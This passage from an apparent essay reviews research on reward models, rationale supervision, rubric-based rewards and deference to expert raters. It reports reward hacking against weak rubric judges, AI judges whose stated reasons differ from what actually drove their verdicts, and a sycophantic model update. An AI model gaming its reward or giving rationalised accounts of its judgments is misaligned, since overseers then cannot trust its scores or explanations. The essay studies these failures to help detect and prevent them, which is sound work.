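Different groups of raters may also defend different habits. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics that would lead an AI judge to the same verdicts as each of two reward models at OpenAI. The reward model trained on general users' preferences favoured answers that accepted the user's premise, sounded confident and delivered something concrete, even with minor inaccuracies. The one trained on the preferences of experts in the company's policies put more weight on accuracy and directness. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, so their values may not explain the whole difference.

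A developer can test a defence of a rater's habit if it rests on a factual claim, such as an editor's belief that famous universities do more reliable work. If users say they like a model that agrees with them, the developer can show them cases where agreement hid a serious mistake and ask again. Some will still prefer agreement, and no experiment can prove that preference wrong.

The developer then has to decide whether to follow the raters. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update partly because its published principles discourage sycophancy, although test users had seemed to like the update. Movva and colleagues relabelled LMArena comparisons in which users had voted against refusals of harmful requests, which improved a safety score by 37% with no loss in general performance. Both decisions are easy to defend, but they replaced the raters' standard with somebody else's. A developer that does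 this should state the new standard openly, just as a journal that overrules its editors' preference for famous universities should state its new rule so that editors and authors can dispute it.

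## Does learning the reasons behind a rating improve a model's judgment?

A rater's verdict records which item won but not why. If an editor prefers the longer of two referee reports because it catches a statistical error, a reward model trained only on her verdict may learn to favour length. If she writes down her reason, a developer can reward the model for finding the error. Rationale supervision means training on raters' reasons as well as their verdicts. It suits generative reward models, which write an assessment of both items before choosing one.

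Training a model on verdicts alone rewards flawed reasoning as much as sound reasoning when the verdict is correct. A wrong method seldom produces the right answer to a hard mathematics problem, but a comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a model with a worthless argument will still be right about half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' critiques with those of human annotators. When the models picked the same winner as the annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were still flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34% of the time.

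### Matching a model's reasons to people's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a measure of how closely a model's reasons match those of human judges. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into "atomic" reasons, each making one concrete point, and merged duplicates. Each comparison then had three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4.

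The model under test lists its own reasons, the most important first, and then gives its verdict. A second language model scores how well each of these reasons matches each human one, from 0 for a miss or a vague remark to 1 for a full match. A reason on either list can count only once, so a model can't cover the whole human list with one broad complaint. The pairing with the highest total score is the one that counts. Rationale consistency is the average, over N comparisons, of that total divided by the number of human reasons:

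RC = (1/N) · Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

Here Sₖ is the best total score for comparison k, and Hₖ is the number of human reasons for it.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and a line about playing in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred response B. They noted that A left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, also chose B. o3 identified three of the experts' four points, including B's omission, and scored 75%. o3-mini favored B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that gave its length as under 100 characters, but didn't check the length of either response. It scored 0%.

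Over the whole set, o3-mini picked winners about as accurately as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 40% consistency. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their measure detects only the mismatch, not any intent to deceive. Some mismatches may also arise because the experts missed a real flaw, since a model gets no credit for finding one they didn't list.

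### Rewarding a right verdict for the right reasons

To train a judge, Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards. The first is 1 if the verdict matches the human one and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the average precision of the reasons. To compute it, they go down the model's list and, at each reason that matches a human one, take the share of reasons so far that match. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons, a model whose first and third reasons match scores (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the same two matches come fourth and fifth, it scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. The model gains by putting the important reasons first and leaving out padding.

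Because the scores for the verdict and the reasons are multiplied, the model gets no reward if the verdict is wrong or none of the reasons match. In another experiment that rewarded only the reasons, the model produced verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, since the reward didn't depend on the verdict.

They compared the combined reward with a reward for the verdict only, using the same training process. The first two rows below show the accuracy of their larger judge. The last two show how well another model did on Arena-Hard after training with each judge as its reward model.

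| Test | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

The first two tests consist largely of questions about code, mathematics and knowledge whose answers a judge can verify. On JudgeBench, the biggest gain was in code, from 76.2% to 95.2%. The researchers attribute the gain in creative writing to constraints in the prompts, such as word limits and required elements, which a policy can neglect more easily when its judge learned from verdicts alone. That makes the gain weaker evidence about taste than it appears. The gain on hard prompts is within the margin of error.

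Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25% before training. It rose to 37% with the combined reward and fell to 21% with the verdict-only reward. The model trained on verdicts alone had largely stopped comparing the responses. The share of its reasons that only praised one side rose from 18% to 62%, whereas the combined reward nearly eliminated such reasons. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, the combined reward raised consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%. The reasons therefore helped there mainly by preventing a decline.

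The way the researchers prepared the reasons may help explain the weak result for creative writing. They told GPT-5 to keep specific faults and drop subjective or vague comments. For the creative-writing set, another model merged the annotators' remarks and discarded "The writing flows naturally" as too vague. Nobody can check such a remark, but it may be why a reader preferred the piece. The procedure could therefore remove the main reason for a rating and keep a minor complaint.

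### Who should write the reasons?

Few datasets include written reasons, because they take raters much longer than verdicts. A cheaper option is to tell a language model which item people preferred and ask it to explain why. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, did this for comparisons of images:

1. A large "teacher" model sees two images, the user's request and the human verdict, and writes reasons that support the verdict.
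2. The teacher then sees the reasons without the verdict and has to work out which image won. About 72% of the explanations pass this check, and the researchers discard the rest.
3. A smaller "student" model learns to write both the reasons and the verdict without any hint.

On an image-editing test, the student agreed with people 80.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a model of the same size that learned from the teacher's ordinary assessments. Hints and filtering together produced better training material, though the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

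The check in the second step shows that the reasons are enough to predict the verdict, but not that they influenced the people who gave it. If people chose an image for its bright colours, the teacher's explanation could instead cite how closely the image matched the request and still pass the check. *RationalRewards* doesn't compare the teacher's reasons with reasons written by people, so it doesn't show which are better for training a model.

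*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that generated reasons can be informative. Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons for known verdicts, or summarised human reviews where these existed. The paper then compared two judges that were almost equally accurate. On HelpSteer3, the first judge's reasons failed to match the reference in 40% of its correct verdicts, and the second's in 59%. A policy trained with the first judge kept improving, but one trained with the second got much worse, even though its reward kept rising. Two judges are too few to prove that the reasons caused the difference. Gemini 3 Pro also checked the matches, and when it served as a judge, its reasons failed to match in only 5.6% of cases, the lowest rate of any model, so the measure may favour its way of reasoning.

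Human reasons seem to make bad critiques easier to detect. In 49 hand-labelled cases from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell sound critiques from flawed ones 73% of the time on its own, and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with a human critique. In the same paper, adding a reward for resembling human critiques raised a small judge model's average accuracy over seven tests from 61.6% to 64.8%.

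### Comparisons with simpler training

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, is less favourable. It trained two models with several methods and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. Rewarding verdicts alone gave 65.9% for the smaller model and 67.4% for the larger, while rewarding consistency with human reasons gave 65.9% and 66.6%. Training on reasons could use only the 12,000 comparisons that came with human critiques, whereas training on verdicts used all 60,000. The reasons may therefore have made up for much of the missing data, but a developer who already had plenty of verdicts would have gained no accuracy by switching.

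Using the human critiques to train a helper model worked better, at 69.2% and 70.3%. For each new comparison, the helper lists the points that a good critique should cover, and a checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The helper applies what it learned from 12,000 critiques to the other 48,000 comparisons. Training the models to imitate the critiques lowered their accuracy at judging short stories, from 62.8% to 60.5% for one and from 67.0% to 63.8% for the other. On the same stories, the larger model scored 69.6% with the helper and 69.3% with a standard method that learns from preferences alone.

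*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People compared 350 pairs of routes and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". One reward model learned to predict only the preferences, and another learned to predict the reasons too. Three annotators judged the resulting routes without knowing which model had produced them. Adding reasons raised their approval from 33.1% to 65.4% when the learned reward had a low weight in the robot's training, and from 23.1% to 66.6% when it had a higher weight.

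However, a version without reasons did just as well, reaching 68.3% and 81.8% with a penalty for large rewards and for sudden changes in reward along the route. Using both the penalty and the reasons gave 67.2% and 80.0%. With so little data, the reasons may have helped mainly by stopping the model from fitting noise, which a generic penalty does with less effort. A study that compares reasons only with a baseline without a penalty can't rule this out.

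### Do people know their own reasons?

All these methods assume that a rater's written reason at least partly explains the verdict. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead offer a plausible theory. In one of its studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Newell and Shanks (2014) object that shoppers may have compared the pairs in sequence and favoured the most recent one, in which case position itself was not the cause of their choice and they did not fail to report it.

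Giving reasons for a choice can also change it. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on qualities that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit.

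That experiment was small, but later studies found similar effects. Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had first given reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked basketball fans to predict real games, and those who analysed their reasons predicted worse. The closest thing to a large replication tested a related effect, that describing a face makes it harder to recognise. In 2014, more than 20 laboratories found that describing a robber just before a line-up lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points, but by only about four when the description came well before the line-up. Expertise may offer some protection, since other work by Wilson found that explaining their attitudes sways people less when they know the subject well.

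A reason can be useful for training even if it didn't cause the verdict. An advertisement that is over its length limit is faulty whether the rater noticed this before or after choosing. But a respectable explanation can hide a biased verdict. If an editor favours a paper because it comes from a famous university, but sincerely writes that the methods looked careful, a model can learn both her bias and her explanation, and it will still have perfect rationale consistency.

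Wang and colleagues point out that asking for reasons also makes raters more careful, which may outweigh the harm in many tasks. A developer can test this by asking a random half of the raters to give reasons with their verdicts and the other half to give verdicts only. If the two groups' verdicts differ, the developer can have the raters judge the disputed cases again to see which verdicts they still accept.

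### When reasoning helps an AI judge

Having a judge write out its reasoning before a verdict is different from training it on human reasons, but the evidence shows a similar pattern. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in models that compared legal answers, which contain claims that a judge can check for support, and found that reasoning usually improved accuracy. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helps when a judge has to verify steps, as in mathematics and code, and adds little when the better answer is obvious. It sometimes does harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of images and text, reasoning helped small models more than large ones. One larger model became better at judging verifiable reasoning but slightly worse at judging open-ended work.

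For fiction, the results are worse. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, using readers' votes as the verdict. Judges that gave only a verdict or a score reached 78% accuracy, while those that learned to reason first reached 72%. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning they learned from, so the experiment doesn't show that good human reasons would also lower accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models on subjective writing, without training them for the task, and found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy.

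Gong, Li and Zhou similarly found that direct fine-tuning on journal tiers beat reasoning for judging research ideas. Other researchers have compared ratings of philosophical arguments made with reasoning to ratings made in a single pass. They have also used reasoning judges to train policies, which is a harder test because training rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) connects some of the failures of reasoning to the psychology of verbal thinking. Like people, models do worse at certain tasks, including face recognition and learning a category from examples, when they reason in words.

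Reasons are most useful when they point to defects that somebody can check. If a grant reviewer writes that the sample is too small to detect the expected effect, a model can learn to look for that problem in other proposals. When a reviewer makes an overall judgment of taste, such as finding a proposal exciting, the reasons that are easiest to state may not be the ones that matter, so a developer would do better to record the verdict than to demand a justification. Most grant decisions involve both kinds of judgment, so a developer could collect reasons for the defects and a separate overall score.

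### Giving approved reasons and acting on them

Even where reasons help, a model may learn to write reasons that people approve of while something else determines its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this rationalization bias, where a judge's persuasive explanations cite features that didn't cause its decision. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested for it by attaching labels to answers, such as "expert" or "human" for the author and "new" or "old" for the date. Two AI judges picked an answer more often when it was labeled "new", but their explanations rarely mentioned the label and cited the quality of the content instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that judges seldom acknowledged such cues, even when swapping them sharply changed the verdict.

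Rationale supervision doesn't solve this problem, because it only compares the model's text with a person's. Multiplying the two rewards means the model earns a high reward only when its verdict is right and its reasons match the person's, but it could still reach the verdict by a shortcut and add the reasons that usually go with it. A developer can check for this by applying the swap test to the stated reason. If an AI judge gives a small sample as its reason for rejecting a paper, the developer can enlarge the sample in the text and ask again. One unchanged verdict proves little, since the paper may have other faults. But if enlarging the sample almost never reverses a rejection, and changing the author's university often does, then sample size has little effect on the judge's verdicts, even though it gives that as the reason.

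## Can a written rubric stand in for judgment?

A rater's rationale comes after the verdict and concerns one item. A rubric states the reasons in advance, as a list of weighted criteria that an AI judge applies to every item. In the usual form of rubric-based reward, the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the item earns:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

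Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the item meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With positive weights, the result lies between 0 and 1.

A funder might be comparing two proposals to study whether free school breakfasts improve children's reading. Proposal A has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of breakfast from that of another year at school. Proposal B has a comparison group, but its applicants haven't justified the number of schools or supplied a timetable. The weights below come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

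| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question that matters to the field | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Has a design that could answer the question | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Justifies the sample size | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Comes from a team that has run a similar study | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Includes a timetable | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Avoids claiming more than the pilot data support | 0.9 | yes | yes |

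Both proposals score 3.6 out of 4.6 points, a reward of 0.78, though most reviewers would call A's fault fatal and B's faults easy to fix. The funder could give the design more weight, but enough minor criteria would still make up for a bad design.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, half in medicine and half in science, by turning a reference answer into a list of criteria. A small open model then wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini judged them against the rubric, and GRPO updated the model. For comparison, they trained the same model with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

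The best rubric-trained model achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from answers that suit that judge. The science test avoids this problem because it has an answer key.

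The best model learned from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, rather than from the weighted sum. The researchers also tried using the same general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every question. This did worse than the question-specific rubrics, so a journal that hopes to train a judge on its standard reviewer form may have the same problem.

### Who writes the criteria

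In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians' rubrics already existed, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
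| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model with a good answer to work from wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. Without such an answer, using its rubrics worked hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer alone.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged answers much less accurately with rubrics they wrote themselves than with rubrics written by people. The test used 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote a short rubric for each pair from the user's request alone. Gemini-3-Flash chose the answer people preferred 56.4% of the time without a rubric, 58.0% with its own rubric, and 85.3% with the annotators' rubric. All seven models tested were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with model-written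 ones, and sampling more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't close the gap.

One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human-written rubric required an answer to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. Human-written rubrics don't always work better, however. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an automated method beat both human-written rubrics and rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge.

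A developer who has a reference answer can also do without a rubric. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 open models a reference answer by GPT-4o and asked them which of two other answers was better. With the reference, the models' average agreement with people rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. Two models that judged their own training answers this way, with references from another strong model, improved by a further 2 to 6 points on tests of open-ended requests, though for one of them the benefit on creative tasks was small.

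Neither form of help transfers easily to grants. A proposal for new research has no reference answer, and a rubric based on previously funded proposals would describe what earlier panels liked. Shi and colleagues also told their judges to discourage material that went beyond the reference, an instruction that would penalise originality in grant review.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

An answer can earn a high rubric score because the judge credits it with meeting criteria that it doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three even stronger models from different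 companies checked the judges' verdicts. On a separate set of answers, its members had agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria the policy had just begun to receive credit for and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Larger policies showed the same pattern. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

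The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer implied but didn't state, and accepted a related claim in place of the required one. A grant form that asks whether applicants "justify the sample size and plan for dropouts" could lead to the first mistake. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) had its annotators split such criteria in two. Better wording won't prevent every error, though. Even with human rubrics, some of Zhang and colleagues' judges noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but still preferred it because its explanation was clearer.

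Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores gave no reason to stop training.

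### When the rubric leaves something out

Replacing the weak judge did not solve the second problem. The panel compared answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to answers from the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. Its average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

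| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors and unwanted material. During training, the policy's answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

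The imbalance is a plausible cause, but Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested it by training on rebalanced rubrics. Adding a few warnings may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from model-written rubrics didn't change the trained model's score, and they suggest that models are bad at anticipating which mistakes matter.

No people took part in the comparison with and without rubrics. Even without a rubric, the panel's instructions listed the first five qualities in the table and emphasized factual correctness, so they amounted to a short general rubric. The reversal shows that a detailed rubric can miss faults that a broad one catches, but it doesn't establish which answers doctors would prefer. The damage was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

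### Trade-offs between criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to the weighted sum. Researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, and its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

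The researchers then grouped the criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss. Their full method, which also cancels a group's credit if the answer meets a certain condition, such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model. The problem didn't arise in writing and dialogue, where AI judges without a rubric preferred the policy trained on the ordinary weighted sum.

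Grouping criteria would give the two breakfast proposals different scores. If the funder gives credit for an important question only when the design could answer it, proposal A's score drops to 2.6 out of 4.6, or 0.57, while B's stays at 0.78.

Many rubrics list criteria without a rule for combining them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that such a rubric can't determine a winner when each item is better on at least one criterion. They gave six AI judges the exact results of comparisons on five criteria and told them not to count criteria and to declare no winner when the results conflicted. The judges still named a winner in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever a judge chose the same item after the researchers swapped the order, that item had won on more criteria.

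Models that reasoned first almost always obeyed the rule. But when the rubric didn't specify a trade-off, even GPT-6.1-sol didn't state the trade-off it had assumed in 29.8% of conflicts. A hiring form has the same gap if it asks for scores on skill and experience, then for a recommendation, without saying how to weigh them. Two interviewers could give the same scores and recommend different candidates, and the form wouldn't show why.

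### Standards that resist being written down

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics lacked the criterion "is concise", which anyone could have added. The tacit-knowledge objection is that experts also rely on standards they can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell, as when we recognise a face without being able to say how.

An editor may sense that a manuscript asks its question at the right moment. If she writes "the question is timely" in the rubric, she names her standard without explaining how to apply it, so the AI judge has to rely on its own interpretation of "timely". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a verdict on borderline cases hides the model's values, because the verdict appears to follow from the rubric. If the editor instead writes "cites five papers from the past two years", any judge can apply the criterion,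 but it no longer captures her standard, and the model being trained can meet it by adding citations.

Standards can also depend on the case. University instructors often supplement a public rubric with private criteria for a particular assignment, according to *ExpertLongBench* (2025). Similarly, a grant reviewer may realise only after reading the proposal that a project needs a statistician.

Some of this knowledge can be written into the rubric. In the Arabic benchmark, AI judges systematically disagreed with experts on criteria that assumed a native speaker's cultural knowledge. The researchers argue that no judge can apply such a criterion fairly unless it includes that knowledge. A criterion can include a fact about a greeting or a proverb, but it is harder to see what an editor could add to a criterion like "timely".

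Defenders of rubrics can accept that a rubric leaves something out, but reply that people can inspect, contest and revise what it includes. A rejected applicant can do little with a number from a reward model trained on comparisons. If a rubric includes the criterion "has led a previous grant", the applicant can object that it excludes newcomers, and the funder can delete it and rescore every proposal. Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance in their rubrics because they could sort the criteria and add up the weights.

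*RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. Late in training on science questions, a stronger judge gave the model 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it, though the score with dropout had still fallen from its earlier peak.

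Reading a rubric doesn't show how a judge will apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicted AI judges' verdicts better than chance from the wording of the criteria, without seeing the answers. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so this could happen even with a perfect judge, but the wording may also sway the verdict. A funder should therefore test its criteria on real proposals before training on those criteria.

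Not every unstated standard is worth keeping. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) notes that teachers' marks vary substantially even with detailed criteria, so part of what a rubric discards may be noise. Goldberg's simple formulas even outperformed the psychologists they imitated. But he derived the weights from the psychologists' decisions, whereas the author of a rubric has to know the weights and state them.

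A funder can test how much its rubric misses by asking several experts to choose independently between proposals with equal rubric scores. If the experts agree no more often than chance would predict, they probably share no standard that the rubric lacks. If they agree more often, the funder can ask them why, add a criterion and repeat the test. If they still agree when nobody can suggest another criterion, they may be using tacit knowledge, or they may share a liking for famous universities. The funder can check for that bias by swapping the university names on the proposals and seeing whether the experts' choices change.

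### Scoring forms for people

People use rubrics too, for example in structured interviews and in Cooper and colleagues' ratings of philosophical arguments. The experiments with AI judges suggest, by analogy, that a form for hiring or grant review should treat a few requirements as essential, so that no number of minor strengths can make up for a missing one, just as a hospital wouldn't accept good references in place of a surgeon's licence.

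The form could also use the criteria to inform an overall judgment instead of replacing it. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss, slightly more than grouping did. But nobody can then recalculate the overall score from the criteria, so a rejected applicant has less to dispute. Reviewers could reduce this problem by explaining any overall score that differs from the weighted sum.

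Applicants adapt to a funder's scoring form much as a policy adapts to a rubric, but more slowly. Once the funder gives points for a public-engagement plan, most proposals will include one, and the criterion will no longer distinguish between them. The funder will have to revise the form from time to time, and decide each time whose criteria to include. No single form could satisfy all the Swiss humanities scholars, but those who read a written one can see that it leaves out originality, and complain.

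## When is it right to train on the verdicts of experts?

An editor may recognise a timely manuscript when she reads it, even if she can't write down what makes it timely. A developer who wants a model to do the same can ask her to judge several hundred manuscripts, then train the model on her verdicts. This is deference, because the developer adopts her standard without being able to check it. Developers place similar trust in physicians who write rubrics, though other people can read the physicians' criteria.

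The argument for deferring to experts is that they can see faults other readers miss. Suppose a proposal plans to use an antibody to measure a protein in blood. Two readers may both find it clear and well argued, but only the one who has used the antibody knows that it also sticks to a different protein. Adding lay readers would make the average score more consistent, but it wouldn't reveal the fault.

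### How accurate are experts?

Psychologists have tested experts in fields where later events show whether a judgment was right. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their members had performed in earlier studies. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges had done well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors had done badly.

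Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, proposed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions if their surroundings contain regular cues and they get enough feedback to learn them. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a recruiter never sees how the rejected applicants would have done, and a grant reviewer may never hear what became of the proposals she scored. Even an excellent biologist may have had little chance to learn how to pick proposals.

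The best-known evidence against experts comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were about as accurate as giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolate from the past. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own areas than well-read outsiders, and the more famous experts tended to do worse. Knowledge did help, since undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts, but the benefit levelled off long before people knew enough to be called experts.

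Tetlock later helped run forecasting tournaments in which some people did well year after year. The organisers found them by scoring everyone's forecasts, which worked better than looking at credentials. Nobody can score judgments about whether a proposal deserves funding in the same way.

These findings are evidence against experts' ability to predict, so they apply only to the factual part of a verdict. A developer can test that part separately, for example by planting statistical errors in some of the proposals and recording which reviewers catch them. There is little reason to give extra weight to a reviewer who misses most of the errors. A reviewer who catches them all has shown that she reads carefully and knows statistics, but her view of which diseases matter most could still be no better than anyone else's.

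Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they all learned from the same people. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each expert judges correctly 80% of the time. One favourable verdict makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is good. Three independent favourable verdicts make them 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the second and third experts repeat what the first one taught them, the odds remain 4 to 1. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) argues that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would have agreed with it whether or not it was true. Most experts are partly independent of each other, and a dataset of their verdicts doesn't show to what extent.

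### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Deferring to experts is hard in philosophy, because equally qualified philosophers hold opposite views on most of the big questions. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of conceptual arguments, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), on the assumption that philosophers who disagree on those questions can still agree about how good an argument is. Each item pairs a position (a short text defending a view) with a critique of it. The rater assesses the critique and usually doesn't have to decide whether the position is true.

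The researchers collected positions on subjects including ethics, politics, decision theory and the risks of AI from sources such as books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 release. To include difficult cases, the researchers selected many of these from a larger set, choosing ones on which the best AI judges disagreed.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

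| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
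| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and a reader who had fully believed the position should now be 75% confident in it. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. Raters often divide the product differently between centrality and strength, because a failed attack on an important claim can look like a successful attack on an unimportant one, so the researchers compare only the product.

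Although the developer defers to the rater, the rubric gives critiques no credit for appeals to authority. A critique that says most philosophers reject dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate, scores zero for strength unless it also gives a reason to reject dualism. Objections that the position's author would obviously have known about, such as merely saying that a policy may have downsides, also earn little or nothing.

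In one position, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a person can accept the report without having an opinion about the marriage. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

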